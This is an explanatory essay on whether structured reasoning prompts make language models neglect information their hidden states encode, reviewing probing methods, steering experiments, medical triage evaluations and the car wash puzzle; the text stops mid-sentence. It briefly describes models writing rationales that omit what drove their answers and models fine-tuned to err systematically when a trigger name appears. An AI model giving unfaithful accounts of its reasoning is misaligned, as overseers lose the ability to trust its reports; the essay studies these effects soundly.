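# Do Structured Reasoning Prompts Make Language Models Ignore What They Internally Represent?

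## What the question means and what evidence would answer it

A structured reasoning prompt is an instruction that tells a language model how to work through a problem before it answers. It may specify the goal, the order of the steps or the format of the reply. Developers write such prompts to get better answers and to make the reasoning easier to check. Researchers have repeatedly found that a model's internal state sometimes carries information that its answer does not reflect. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) reports that in emergency triage, a classifier applied to a model's internal state almost perfectly separated the cases that should be flagged from those that should not, while the model's own answers flagged only 45% of the cases that should have been flagged.

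A prompt that takes a model through fixed steps might make it ignore something it already represents, such as the fact, in the car wash puzzle, that the car has to come along. The prompt might also make no difference, or it might help the model use that information in its answer. Deciding between these possibilities requires defining some terms and running a particular kind of experiment.

### Hidden states, probes and written reasoning

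A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector of numbers for each token, called the hidden state or activation. Qwen3-14B, a mid-sized open model, has 40 layers and 5,120 numbers in each hidden state. After the last layer, a step called the readout converts the latest token's hidden state into a probability for every possible next token. The model picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

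A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on hidden states while leaving the model itself unchanged. They collect examples with known labels, save the hidden state for each, and fit a formula that predicts the label from the state. The usual choice is logistic regression:

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the hidden state, w holds one weight for each number in h, and b is a constant. The function σ converts the weighted sum into a probability. The weights w define a direction in the space of hidden states, and the probe measures how far a state lies along it. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk, 2026) uses this form after putting every entry of h on a common scale. If the probe predicts labels well on examples outside its training set, the property is decodable.

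Many studies score probes by AUROC, which does not depend on where one sets the cut-off between yes and no:

AUROC = Pr(a random positive case scores higher than a random negative case)

The triage classifier's ranking score was 0.982, where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0. The model's 45% is a share of positive cases, so the difference between the two numbers is not meaningful.

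*Learning to Read Out* (2026) explains geometrically why a probe and the model's own readout can disagree. The probe learns its direction from the labels, whereas the readout, when choosing between two answer words, can use only the difference between the weights for those words. If the hidden states separate the cases along some other direction, they contain information that the answer does not express. In one model, Pythia-6.9B, the hidden states encoded whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural earlier in training than the readout expressed it.

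A chain of thought is the reasoning text a model writes before its answer. Some recent models have a thinking mode, in which they write a long chain of thought before replying. In free-form reasoning, the prompt lets the model choose the steps and format ("think it through, then answer"). A scaffold specifies both ("state the goal, list the constraints, then fill in these fields").

Two interventions change hidden states while a model runs. In activation patching, researchers copy a hidden state from one run into another and check whether the output changes. In steering, they add a chosen vector v to the hidden states during generation, so that h becomes h + αv, where α sets the strength. Both test how hidden states affect the output, which a probe cannot do.

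### Two lines of research

Alain and Bengio proposed linear probes in 2016 and compared them to thermometers placed throughout a network. Burns and colleagues applied probes to truth in 2022 with Contrast-Consistent Search, a method that needs no labels. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) explain in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* that the method searches for a probe whose probabilities for a statement and its negation add up to about one, with an extra term that excludes the trivial solution of 0.5 for both. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) recounts critics' evidence that such probes fail to find "knowledge" when truth is not the most salient feature of the text.

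Li and colleagues (2023) changed the hidden states as well as reading them. They found directions that correlate with truth and shifted the hidden states along them while the model wrote, which reduced false answers. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad and colleagues studied hallucinations, which are fluent but false statements, and found cases where the hidden states encoded the right answer while the model kept giving a wrong one.

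Other researchers compared the written chain with the answer, without examining hidden states. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) summarise the two founding results in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*. Turpin and colleagues (2023) found that models write plausible rationales that omit the feature that drove the answer. Lanham and colleagues (2023) found that how much an answer depends on its chain varies with the model's size and the task. A chain is faithful if it reports what determined the answer. Faithfulness differs from the probe-output gap because a chain can report this accurately and still omit a relevant fact that the hidden states contain.

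### Decodable, usable, and blocked by the scaffold

"The prompt makes the model ignore what it represents" bundles together three claims, and a study can establish one without the others.

The weakest claim is that the information is decodable, and a well-controlled probe establishes only this. *Language models represent more about emphasis than they can tell you* (2026) uses "represented" to mean that a linear classifier trained on labelled data can recover the information, without implying that the model can use it during generation.

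An intervention is needed to show that the model could use the information. Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Causal Tongue-Tie*, tested eight models on 80 questions whose text contradicts common sense, such as by stipulating that smoking prevents lung cancer. They defined the gap as probe accuracy minus output accuracy on the same items. The probe recovered the answer supported by the text at least 96.9% of the time, while the models' yes-or-no answers matched it 35% to 52.5% of the time. For the 42 questions that one model, Qwen2.5-7B, had answered wrong, Ding and Zhang then replaced its late hidden state with the state from a matched commonsense question. Accuracy rose from zero to 57.1%, well above the controls. Pushing along the single direction they had identified changed accuracy by at most 2.5 points.

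The patching result does not show that the run with the wrong answer could have used information it already contained. The copied state came from the very end of a 28-layer model, where the donor run's answer was almost settled. Copying in a nearly finished answer shows only that late states determine outputs, which is true of any such model.

Attributing a gap to the scaffold also requires testing the same model when it reasons freely. If the same gap appears without the scaffold, it is not evidence against the scaffold.

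### The four-figure comparison

To settle the question, an experiment would measure probe accuracy and output accuracy on the same items under free-form reasoning and under a structured prompt. It would then intervene on the hidden states to test whether this restores the correct answer in the output.

Suppose researchers write 200 travel plans. In half of them, the second train leaves before the first arrives, so the plan fails. With the free-form prompt, the researchers tell the model to think the plan through and say whether it works. With the scaffold, they tell it to list the trains and add up the fares before saying whether the plan works. For each prompt, they train a separate probe to predict from the hidden state whether a plan works, and they test it on plans it has not seen. Guessing scores 50%. The table gives four possible outcomes, in per cent correct.

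| Outcome | Probe, free-form | Output, free-form | Probe, scaffold | Output, scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The scaffold causes neglect | 95 | 90 | 94 | 60 |
| The gap existed anyway | 95 | 62 | 94 | 60 |
| The scaffold stops the information from forming | 95 | 90 | 58 | 57 |
| The scaffold repairs a gap | 95 | 62 | 94 | 90 |

In the first row, the gap grows from 5 points to 34 with the scaffold, while the probe's score barely changes. The conflict between the trains can still be read from the model's internal state, but the answers no longer reflect it. The second row has the same scaffolded figures, and anyone who measured only those would wrongly blame the prompt. In the third row, the gap under the scaffold is only one point, but this small gap is misleading because the probe's score has fallen close to chance. Adding up fares has apparently kept the model from comparing the times.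 A better final instruction might fix the first problem but would do little for the third, where the model has to do different work earlier on.

Averages are not quite enough, because the probe and the output might be right on different plans. Suppose the first row holds, with the scaffolded model getting 80 plans wrong. It got 64 of those right in free form, and the probe is still correct on 60 of the 64 under the scaffold, so those 60 plans are the candidates for neglect.

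In the scaffolded run, the researchers then strengthen whatever the hidden state already shows along the probe's direction. If this corrects 45 of the 60 wrong answers, and a random push of equal size corrects only 6, the case for neglect is strong. The researchers must take the sign of the push from the hidden state, because taking it from the answer key would supply the information they claim to have found. They must also count how many of the 120 correct answers the push makes wrong, because with only two possible answers, any disturbance that reduces the model to guessing will correct about half of its errors.

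The probe also has to read hidden states from during or after the reasoning. A token's hidden state depends only on the text up to that token, so if the travel plan comes before the instructions, the states over the plan are identical under both prompts and a probe there will find no difference.

Many published studies use a direct answer as their baseline, but the model may have reasoned in writing before giving it. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, looked at 20 published comparisons and found that 16 did not prevent this. They also tested 36 models. Chain of thought improved the most accurate model's score by 2.7 points over a baseline where they only requested a direct answer, and by 16.0 points over one where they forced it. A study that compares a scaffold with "no reasoning" may therefore be comparing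 it with free-form reasoning.

### How a probe can mislead

All of this relies on the probe's score meaning what it seems to mean. One danger is that the probe learns the task itself. A hidden state has thousands of entries, and a classifier with enough freedom can memorise almost any labelling of them. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check: give each word a random label, train the same kind of probe on those labels, and see how well it does. Since the labels mean nothing, any success belongs to the probe. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the resulting measure:

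selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A probe that scores 97% on the real task and 92% on the control has a selectivity of only 5 points, so its high accuracy is little evidence about the model. Ding and Zhang used shuffled labels as a control and found a selectivity of 30 to 36 points. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks give a word like "love" the same label everywhere, even though it can be a noun or a verb. The paper argues that a probe that only memorises therefore does best, and that the task hardly resembles language.

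A probe can also pick up a confound, another property that happens to go along with the label. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) report an example in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*. They gave Qwen3-14B 750 problems, 250 from each of three benchmarks that stand for deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning (abduction is inference to the best explanation). A probe at layer 32 identified the type of reasoning with 100% accuracy. The researchers then used regression to predict each hidden state from three format features: source benchmark, number of answer options and response length. When they subtracted this prediction and retrained the probe on what remained, its accuracy fell to about 33.5%, close to the 33.3% expected from guessing.

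Every deductive problem came from one benchmark, every inductive problem from another and every abductive problem from a third. A probe that recognised only the benchmark would therefore have scored the original 100%, so that score was not evidence for distinct modes of reasoning. The experiment does not establish the authors' stronger conclusion, that format drove the entire separation. Because each reasoning type had its own source, regressing out the source also removes any real trace of reasoning type, and the authors acknowledge that the regression may remove genuine signal.

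This matters for any comparison of two prompts, since a scaffold and a free-form prompt differ in format by definition. Such differences show up clearly inside models. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) reports that across 14 models, a linear probe identified the category of the active system prompt with a mean accuracy of 97.8%, compared with 21% for guessing, and with more than 85% at every layer. Suppose the travel researchers pool their two conditions and train one probe to predict whether the model will answer correctly. The model is correct in 90% of the free-form runs and 60% of the scaffolded ones. A probe that detected only which prompt was used, and nothing about the trains, would reach an AUROC of 0.70.

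Training a separate probe for each prompt removes that shortcut but makes the two probes harder to compare. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) built directions meant to capture whether a model represents that it is being tested, keeping the task text identical and changing only the wording around it. Directions built from the same wording but different halves of the items had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, where 1 means identical. Across wordings, the similarity fell to 0.37. A probe trained on free-form runs may therefore fail on scaffolded runs because the information lies along another direction. Even a probe trained on the scaffolded runs can miss information that is present. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out that a failed linear probe may mean only that a linear probe cannot recover the structure. This makes the case in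 the table's third row, where the information seems not to form, the hardest to prove.

Written reasoning adds its own confound, because just before a model writes a word, its hidden state must contain what it needs to produce that word. Han and colleagues tested puzzles in which the model names a wrong candidate before the right one. At the token before the wrong name, a probe on Qwen3.5-4B recovered the coming name 96.6% of the time and the eventual answer only 22.1% of the time, close to the 18.6% expected from guessing. But with a different model in thinking mode, ordinary exam questions and a different kind of probe, the final answer was the easier of the two to read. In the travel example, a free-form probe placed right before the answer could score 90% by reading the word about to appear. This shortcut is less of a worry for the plans that count under the scaffold, because there the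 probe is right even though the coming word is wrong.

Finally, a probe may detect information that the model does not use to produce its answer. Goel and colleagues planted errors in the earlier steps of arithmetic problems. Their probes detected these errors with an AUROC above 0.98 in every model but could not distinguish the ones that would spoil the final answer (0.47 to 0.53). Steering along a readable direction can also work no better than steering along a random one. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that both kinds of steering redirected an agent's move to the intended one in 3.6% of cases. Such failures do not prove that the information is unused, because the steering may have been too crude. Steering along Ding and Zhang's direction did not flip answers. But erasing it removed 96% of the difference between the model's predictions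 for paired questions, while erasing a random direction removed none, so the direction clearly took part in the computation.

### The closest published studies

A short literature search in December 2026 found no study that reports all four figures for both a scaffold and free-form reasoning on the same items, with or without the intervention. Several studies come close, and the search may have missed one that meets all these conditions.

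Mallen and colleagues used a design that suits this question, but they induced the errors by fine-tuning rather than with a reasoning prompt. They trained models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appears in the prompt and to make systematic errors when the name is "Bob". Probes trained on the correct labels reached an AUROC of 0.867 in Alice's contexts and 0.862 in Bob's. As a proxy for behaviour, they used final-layer probes trained on the labels each character was meant to give, and these fell from about 0.87 to 0.53. This deliberately produces the neglect pattern in the table's first row. It proves that a few words in a prompt can make a model's answers diverge from information that stays decodable, at least in a model trained to behave that way. It doesn't establish whether an ordinary scaffold has the same effect on an ordinary model.

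Goel and colleagues compared Qwen3-4B with thinking mode off and on. The probe's AUROC was 0.990 with thinking off and 0.989 with it on, while accuracy on problems with planted errors fell from 27.9% to 1.2%. This resembles neglect, but the steady probe score is weak evidence for it, because they ran the probe on the prompt before any thinking had begun, and it detected the planted error rather than the answer. Accuracy on problems without errors also fell, from 29.1% to 12.8%, so thinking mode hurt performance generally in this set-up. Replies in thinking mode averaged only 89.5 tokens, which is very short for such a mode, so a length limit may have cut the reasoning off.

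The remaining candidates each lack more of the needed evidence. Cheng, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models*, found that step-by-step prompts raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B on the exam benchmark MMLU from 80.8% to 91.6%, while the AUROC for detecting its errors from token probabilities fell from 0.80 to 0.76. They deliberately excluded trained probes. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?*, tested 16 models on the same 4,411 items in varied wordings, formats, contexts and languages. They measured how far the hidden states shifted, but not whether the correct answer could still be decoded from them. Among items Qwen2.5-7B had first answered correctly, its accuracy under a new kind of variation was 83.8% where the hidden states had stayed stable and 66.3% where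 they had not.

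## Emergency triage: a large gap without a reasoning scaffold

*Interpretability without actionability* reports a 53-point gap between what a probe recovers from a model and what the model answers, under a prompt that imposed no reasoning steps. The researchers told Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, that it was a triage assistant for a health programme and that a care coordinator had passed on a patient's message. They asked it to say whether the message contained a clinical hazard, and to recommend an action if it did or offer reassurance if it did not. The model replied in free text.

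Physicians judged 144 of the 400 messages hazardous and 256 benign. A program searched each reply for phrases such as "call 911", "same day" or "contact your provider", and counted a hazard as detected if it found one. By this count the model detected 65 of the 144 hazards, a sensitivity of 45.1%. It left 216 of the 256 benign messages unflagged, a specificity of 84.4%. For the probe, the researchers averaged the hidden states over all input tokens and fitted a logistic regression at each of the model's 28 layers. The best probe, at layer 23, reached an AUROC of 0.982.

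A gap can therefore arise without a scaffold. The study had no scaffolded condition, so it doesn't show whether fixed steps would have widened or narrowed the gap. The prompt also had no instruction to think before answering, so the study tested unstructured replies more than free-form reasoning.

### How large the gap is

The 53-point gap comes from subtracting a sensitivity of 0.451 from an AUROC of 0.982, although the two measure different things. Comparing accuracy is fairer. The layer-23 probe classified 96.3% of cases correctly, and the model's replies were correct in 70.3%, a difference of 26 points.

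Part of that difference comes from the phrase list. The model often recommended urgent action in the third person ("contact the patient's healthcare provider"), which is a natural way to address a care coordinator, but the list mainly covered advice addressed to the patient. With a refined list, the researchers counted 105 hazards as detected, or 72.9%, so about half of the 79 apparent misses did recommend action. This reduces the gap on the paper's own measure from 53 points to 25. The smaller figure appears in the appendix, but the abstract still gives the larger one.

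The probe's score has a separate problem because the messages came from two sources. A physician wrote 200 for the study, and the other 200 were real messages from patient encounters.

| Source | Hazards | Benign |
|---|---|---|
| Written by a physician | 132 | 68 |
| Real messages | 12 | 188 |

Suppose a classifier recognised only the source and gave every physician-written message a higher score than every real one. AUROC compares each hazard with each benign case, which makes 144 × 256 = 36,864 pairs. The classifier ranks a pair correctly when the hazard is physician-written and the benign case is real, and it earns half credit when both come from the same source:

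- correct: 132 × 188 = 24,816 pairs
- tied: 132 × 68 + 12 × 188 = 11,232 pairs
- AUROC = (24,816 + 11,232 / 2) / 36,864 ≈ 0.83

A classifier with no medical knowledge would therefore score 0.83 on this data. It would also be right in 80% of cases, compared with 70.3% for the model.

However, source alone cannot produce an AUROC of 0.982, which leaves about 660 pairs in the wrong order. Even if all of them fell among the 8,976 pairs in which a physician wrote both messages, the probe would still rank 93% of those pairs correctly. On the same physician-written cases, the model flagged 47% of the hazards and 32% of the benign messages according to the original phrase list, so its replies hardly separated the two. For the real messages, the same calculation gives a lower limit of only about 0.71, based on 12 hazards. The paper breaks down the model's replies by source but gives the probe's results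 only for all 400 cases together, so these lower limits are the best available. They assume that the reported AUROC comes from a single ranking of all the cases, so they are approximate if the researchers averaged it over the five rounds of cross-validation.

The probe may also have detected differences in wording rather than a judgement of urgency. Its AUROC was already 0.964 at layer 0, where the model has done little to combine the words. Hidden states that early, averaged over a whole message, mostly reflect which words occur, and a message about an overdose uses different words from one about a refill. A probe can pick up that difference even if the model has not inferred that the patient is in danger.

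Some information that the probe could read was evidently not reaching the model's answers, though much less than the 53-point gap suggests. Under the original phrase list, the model flagged 40 benign cases and missed 79 hazards. If it had applied a cut-off to a ranking, that ranking would have placed each of the 40 benign cases above each of the 79 hazards. Those 3,160 misordered pairs would limit its AUROC to 0.91, so a strict cut-off on a ranking as good as the probe's cannot explain the errors. Under the refined list, which leaves 39 misses and the same 40 false alarms, the limit is 0.96.

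### Four attempts to repair the answers

If the model holds the information but fails to use it, changing the right hidden states should correct its answers. The researchers tried four methods and counted misses fixed (hazards newly flagged) and hits broken (hazards no longer flagged).

| Intervention | Misses fixed | Hits broken |
|---|---|---|
| Concept steering: hazard concepts set to zero | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
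| Control: random concepts set to zero | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Autoencoder features, normal or double strength | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Patching, strength 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 |
| Patching, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Truthfulness vector, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Truthfulness vector, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |
| Control: random vector, strength 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 |
| Control: random vector, strength 5 | 3 of 79 | 9 of 65 |

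Concept steering used a different model, Steerling-8B, which passes its computation through a layer of 33,732 named medical concepts. Researchers can overwrite each concept's value, which ranges from 0 to 1. The table gives the best result with hazard-related concepts on the physician-written cases. That result came from switching the concepts off, although one would expect switching them on to help. Switching off random concepts fixed more misses. Since 99.92% of the concept values were already below 0.01, this layer seems to carry little of the information that determines the answer.

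A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite a hidden state as a sum of directions, called features. Ideally, only a few features are active at a time and each matches a recognisable concept, so researchers can turn one up without disturbing the rest. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features on Qwen's layer 14 and found 3,695 that differed between hazardous and benign cases. They then held the top 20 at their average level in the hits, but no answer changed category, even at double strength. They attribute this to later layers compensating for the edit. They may be right, but the method also replaces the original hidden state with an imperfect reconstruction, and turning up random features changed nothing either. Since a weak push along a random vector changed 14 answers in the same model, the edit may never have taken effect.

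For the paper's "activation patching", the researchers subtracted the average hidden state of the misses from that of the hits and added the resulting vector at layer 22, rather than copying a hidden state from another run. The truthfulness vector is the same difference computed at layer 23, so the two interventions are almost the same, and their results were similar. At strength 5, patching gained a net 11 cases and the truthfulness vector a net 10, while the random vector lost a net 6, so the direction seems to matter. The researchers ran out of computing time before testing a random vector at strength 10, where the best result occurred.

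Even that result, in which the push fixed 19 misses and broke 4 hits, is hard to interpret. The push was always towards flagging, and the comparison does not count new false alarms among the 256 benign cases. A push that made the model flag every message would fix all 79 misses and break no hits. The researchers also computed the vector from the same cases they tested it on. About half of the "misses" were replies that recommended action in different wording, so changing "contact the patient's provider" to "contact your provider" would have counted as a correction. The vector may therefore partly encode how the model phrases its advice.

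These failures don't prove that the model makes no use of the hazard information. The vector that separated hits from misses had a cosine similarity of only 0.50 with the direction that separated hazards from benign cases. Of the attempts on Qwen, only the autoencoder edit aimed to strengthen the hazard signal itself, and none erased it to see whether the model then caught fewer hazards. Ding and Zhang's direction also failed to flip answers, yet erasing it showed that the model relied on it. The triage study does show that reading a hazard off the hidden states with 96% accuracy did not provide a dependable way to correct the reply.

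### Forced letters and free text

The researchers let Qwen answer in free text because a dispute had begun over how answer formats affect triage tests. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) started the dispute by testing the consumer health service that OpenAI launched in January 2026. Ramaswamy's team wrote 60 vignettes and made 16 versions of each, changing details such as the patient's race or a friend's reassurance, to obtain 960 responses. The prompt required a short explanation, then one letter from A (monitor at home) to D (go to the emergency department now), then a confidence score. The model had to choose a letter even if it would normally ask a question first.

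In 33 of the 64 responses to clear emergencies, the service recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, which is under-triage. Those 64 responses came from only four vignettes about two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood), and asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 failures. In a supplementary set of textbook emergencies such as stroke and anaphylaxis, the service made no such error in 128 responses. Some of the asthma explanations mentioned the warning sign, a slightly raised carbon dioxide level, but gave it too little weight because the patient could still speak in full sentences. Ramaswamy and colleagues acknowledge that requiring the model to answer with a letter cannot capture the hedged advice it might give in open conversation.

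Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, attribute much of the failure to a cut-off. In decision theory, someone who wants to minimise expected cost should refer a patient when the probability of an emergency exceeds

p* = cost of a needless referral / (cost of a needless referral + cost of a missed emergency)

If a missed emergency is ten times as bad as a needless referral, the cut-off p* is 1/11, or about 9%. Yamin and colleagues asked several models for the probability of an emergency and, in a separate query, for a recommendation. The probabilities ranked the cases with AUROCs of 0.95 to 0.99, although the emergencies were variants of the same four vignettes. One of the models was GPT-5-mini, which reportedly underlies ChatGPT Health. When the researchers told it that a missed emergency was five or ten times worse than a needless referral,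 the share of emergencies it referred rose by roughly 50%, with no increase in needless referrals. The added sentence about priorities helped the model act on an estimate it could already produce. The cut-off does not explain the whole gap, because at the same rate of false alarms ChatGPT Health still caught fewer emergencies than a cut-off on GPT-5-mini's probabilities would catch.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, first blamed the answer format instead, but later had to revise that explanation. Their first study used 17 new scenarios and five models. Accuracy was 63.6% under the exam-style prompt and 70.1% with patient-style messages and free-text answers. For one asthma case, they changed only the output format. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 runs when it had to answer with a letter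 and in all 25 when it answered in free text. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 0 emergency recommendations to 25, while two Claude models recommended emergency care in all 25 runs under both formats.

The second study used the 60 original vignettes and six models, and the overall result reversed. The researchers tested each of two wordings of the patient's message with each of two kinds of answer. "Under-triage" in the table refers to the four emergency vignettes.

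| Message | Answer | Accuracy | Under-triage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | Letter, with the full exam-style prompt | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original wording | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient-style rewrite | Letter only | 84.4% | 20.8% |
| Patient-style rewrite | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |

The replies behind the 50% in the last row were less alarming than the rate itself, which looks like a replication of the original failure rate. Every reply that counted as under-triage received a C, and none a lower grade. For ketoacidosis without laboratory results, the models typically told the patient to check glucose and ketones at once, to be seen that day, and to go to the emergency department if the readings were high. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, two of the six models tested, graded such replies under instructions to score the main recommendation and ignore the conditions attached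 to it. When the six models had to answer the same message with a letter, they chose D all 12 times.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues therefore withdrew their earlier claim that natural interaction rescues triage performance. They also caution that each format elicits a new response, so their design can't fully separate a change in the advice from a change in its scoring. ChatGPT Health under-triaged one of the four emergency vignettes in their basic form, without the 16 variations. That result is a fairer comparison for their figures than the 52% across all variants.

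Scoring prose is also a problem for the Qwen study. Its model could answer freely instead of having to choose a letter, but a program then had to reduce each reply to yes or no. That program would have counted "go to the emergency department if your glucose is high" as a detected hazard, and it would have missed urgent advice phrased in words that were not on its list.

### What the format changed inside the models

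In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) looked for the effect of format in the hidden states of three open models. They gave each model the 60 cases as patient-style messages, with or without multiple-choice instructions at the end. Compared with multiple choice, free text raised accuracy by 16.7 points in Gemma 3 4B and lowered it by 10.0 points in Gemma 3 12B. It also lowered accuracy by 6.7 points in Qwen3-8B, but that difference could easily be chance.

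A probe on the patient's message detected whether emergency care was among the acceptable answers with an AUROC of 0.95 to 1.00 under both the letter and free-text formats. This agreement is expected because the message came before the instructions. The last token of the prompt is more informative because it comes after them. The AUROC there for letter and free text was 0.87 and 0.88 in Gemma 3 4B, 0.84 and 0.80 in Gemma 3 12B, and 0.53 and 0.49 in Qwen3-8B. Qwen3-8B still answered three quarters of the multiple-choice cases correctly, so a probe near chance does not mean the model had lost the information. The researchers ran this probe on autoencoder features that left out about a third of Qwen's hidden state, which may explain the near-chance result.

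The smallest model comes closest to showing that a format can make a model neglect what it represents. Urgency was equally decodable under both formats, but accuracy was 55.0% with letters and 71.7% in free text. In 14 cases the model chose B when the right answer was C, although its free-text reply was correct. When the researchers shuffled which letter stood for which recommendation, accuracy with letters rose to 69.8%, so most of the deficit came from one particular pairing of letters and options rather than from the multiple-choice format itself. Fraile Navarro and colleagues also tried to change the letter answers by editing the features most associated with the format, but at most 2 of 60 changed.

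Only one of these triage tests used an actual reasoning scaffold, a small extension to the six-model experiment. The researchers put a long instruction before each patient-style message, telling the model to reason like a frontline clinician and to separate how serious a condition might be from how urgently it needed attention. The model then had to choose one of four categories. Compared with the letter-only answers to the same messages, accuracy rose from 86.7% to 90.0% in GPT-5.3 Instant and from 85.8% to 88.3% in GPT-5.4. It fell in the other four models, by 3 to 7 points in three of them and from 81.7% to 66.7% in Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each scaffold figure comes from a single run over 60 cases, where two patients account for 3 points, so only the drop in Gemini 3.1 Pro is large enough to stand out. The size of the effect also depends on the baseline. GPT-5.3 Instant scored 74.2% in free text,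 and the scaffold seems to add 16 points when compared with that figure.

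## The car wash puzzle: prompts that make the model state its goal

In the car wash puzzle, someone wants to wash their car at a car wash 100 metres away and must choose whether to walk or drive. They have to drive, because the car must be there, but most of the language models that researchers tested in early 2026 recommended walking. The puzzle spread that February, after a Mastodon user posted a 50-metre version that four chat assistants got wrong. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a follow-up test of 53 models in which only five answered correctly across repeated trials.

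The missing fact is so ordinary that a model that fails the puzzle has probably learned it. The puzzle is therefore a good test of whether a scaffold helps a model apply a fact it could easily produce when asked, or leads the model to leave it out.

### A template with a line for the task

Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, tested a scaffold called STAR (Situation, Task, Action, Result). Job candidates use it to organise interview answers, and Jo had built it into InterviewMate, an interview-coaching app. Under a STAR prompt, the model must describe the situation, say what needs to be accomplished, choose an action that achieves it and state the outcome. Jo asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 the 100-metre question 20 times under each of six system prompts.

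| System prompt | First answer was "drive" |
|---|---|
| None | 0 of 20 |
| Role of an expert adviser | 0 of 20 |
| Role and facts about the user | 6 of 20 |
| Role and STAR | 17 of 20 |
| Role, STAR and facts | 19 of 20 |
| Role, STAR, facts and background notes | 20 of 20 |

The facts about the user, which included the model of her car and that it was parked in the driveway, helped far less than STAR, which supplied no facts. A gap that large would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.001). Jo explains that the model writes the Task line before its recommendation, so everything after that line depends on it. In all 17 correct replies, the Task line was about getting the car to the car wash, and in the three wrong ones it was about getting the person there. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, since a model that was already going to answer "drive" would probably write a Task line about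 the car anyway. Jo could have tested this by writing the Task line for the model and varying only its subject.

The STAR prompt opened by telling the model to think problems through carefully. If the role prompt opened the same way, as seems likely, it roughly amounted to a prompt for free-form reasoning, and the model scored zero with it. After each wrong answer, Jo asked how the car would get washed if its owner walked. Without a system prompt, the model then corrected itself 19 times out of 20. The question was leading, but these corrections make it hard to argue that the model lacked the relevant fact.

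On this one question, a scaffold led a model to use a fact that it otherwise left out. Jo did not examine hidden states, so the study can't show whether the fact was decodable in the runs that ended in "walk". Jo also didn't test a version of the question in which walking is right, so STAR may have worked partly by making the model favour driving in general.

### The same template in a longer prompt

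*Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) examines why InterviewMate itself later answered "walk". This time the model was Claude Sonnet 4.6. With the original ten-line STAR prompt, it answered "drive" in 20 of 20 trials, and then in 100 of 100. The app's own prompt had grown to more than 60 lines, which included the same four steps, a job candidate's persona, a target of 30 to 60 words for most answers and advice such as "Lead with specifics". With this prompt, the model answered "drive" in 0 of 20 trials for one candidate's profile and 6 of 20 for another.

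Jo blames the order of the reply, in which the answer came before the reasoning that should have informed it. In a separate manual test, the model opened with "Short answer: Walk", went through the four steps, stated that the car had to be driven there, and ended by recommending driving. The same problem also arises with JSON and other fixed formats.

The main experiment gives this explanation less support than the example does. Jo also counted how many replies mentioned that the car had to be there, and found none of 20 with the first profile and only 7 of 20 with the second. If the model had just reasoned too late, most replies should have mentioned the constraint after the answer, but most never mentioned it. The word limit or the interview persona may have cut the reasoning short. The two prompts differed in so many ways that the study can't separate these causes.

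There is also no trial of Sonnet 4.6 without STAR, so the newer model might have scored well on the short prompt anyway. The comparison does show that one prompt can get a perfect score and another zero even when both include the same four steps.

### Taking away the reason to drive

One puzzle can't show whether a scaffold improves reasoning about unstated requirements in general. *The Model Says Walk* presents the Heuristic Override Benchmark, a set of 500 prompts about everyday choices. Most of them combine a tempting cue, such as a short distance or a low price, with an unstated constraint that rules out the tempting option. The researchers ran 14 models ten times on each prompt. Under strict scoring, a prompt counts as correct only if all ten answers are right. The best model by this measure, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 74.6%.

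Average accuracy over single answers was higher, at 84.2% on the 142 main prompts in which the constraint applies. It fell to 61.5% on prompts like the car wash, where an object must be at the destination. Telling models to list the conditions their goal required before answering seemed to help, raising the strict score over all 500 prompts by 9.0 points for GPT-5.4 and 6.6 points for Llama 4 Scout, but only 0.2 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

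Llama 4 Scout's overall score rose even though it got worse at noticing the constraint, the ability the scaffold was meant to improve. The 500 prompts include 141 rewrites in which the constraint no longer applies, so the tempting option is correct. Llama's strict score rose from 28.4% to 58.2% on these rewrites but fell from 66.9% to 57.0% on the main prompts, where it had to notice the constraint.

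The rewrites also expose the opposite error. In one pair from the benchmark, the first prompt is about getting a car washed before a road trip, with the car wash five minutes away. The second is about picking up a gift card from the same car wash, so the right answer changes from "drive" to "walk". A model that always recommends driving gets the first prompt right without considering where the car is. *The Model Says Walk* therefore scores the two together:

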